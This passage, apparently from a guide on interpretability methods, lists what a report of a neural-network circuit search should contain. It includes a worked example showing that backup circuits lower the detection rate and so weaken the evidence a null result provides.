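- **The search space.** The type of component, the largest circuit allowed and the faithfulness it had to reach.
- **The test conditions.** The prompts, the replacement values, the direction of patching and the output measure, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.
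- **Sensitivity.** The smallest effect that the experiment could have detected.
- **Checks on the intervention.** Evidence that the code changed the intended component, that the change could affect the measured output, and how the result compares with matched controls.
- **Tests for redundancy.** Which groups the researcher ablated together, whether backups appeared after one stage was removed, and whether one component's effect changed when another was altered, as the transport contrast measures.
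- **Detection and false-alarm rates.** How many known circuits the same procedure found, how many it missed, how closely they resemble the target, and how often it reported a circuit where there was none.
- **What remains unexplained.** The share of the behaviour that the search could not attribute to anything, including any error nodes.

The detection rate needs to be broken down by whether circuits have backups. Suppose a team tests its search on 20 planted circuits and finds all 14 that have no backups, but only 3 of the 6 that do. The overall detection rate is 85%. With that rate and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a null result would lower the probability that a circuit is present from 50% to 14%. But if the circuit the team is looking for is likely to have backups, the relevant detection rate is closer to 50%, and at 50% the same null result would lower the probability only to 36%.
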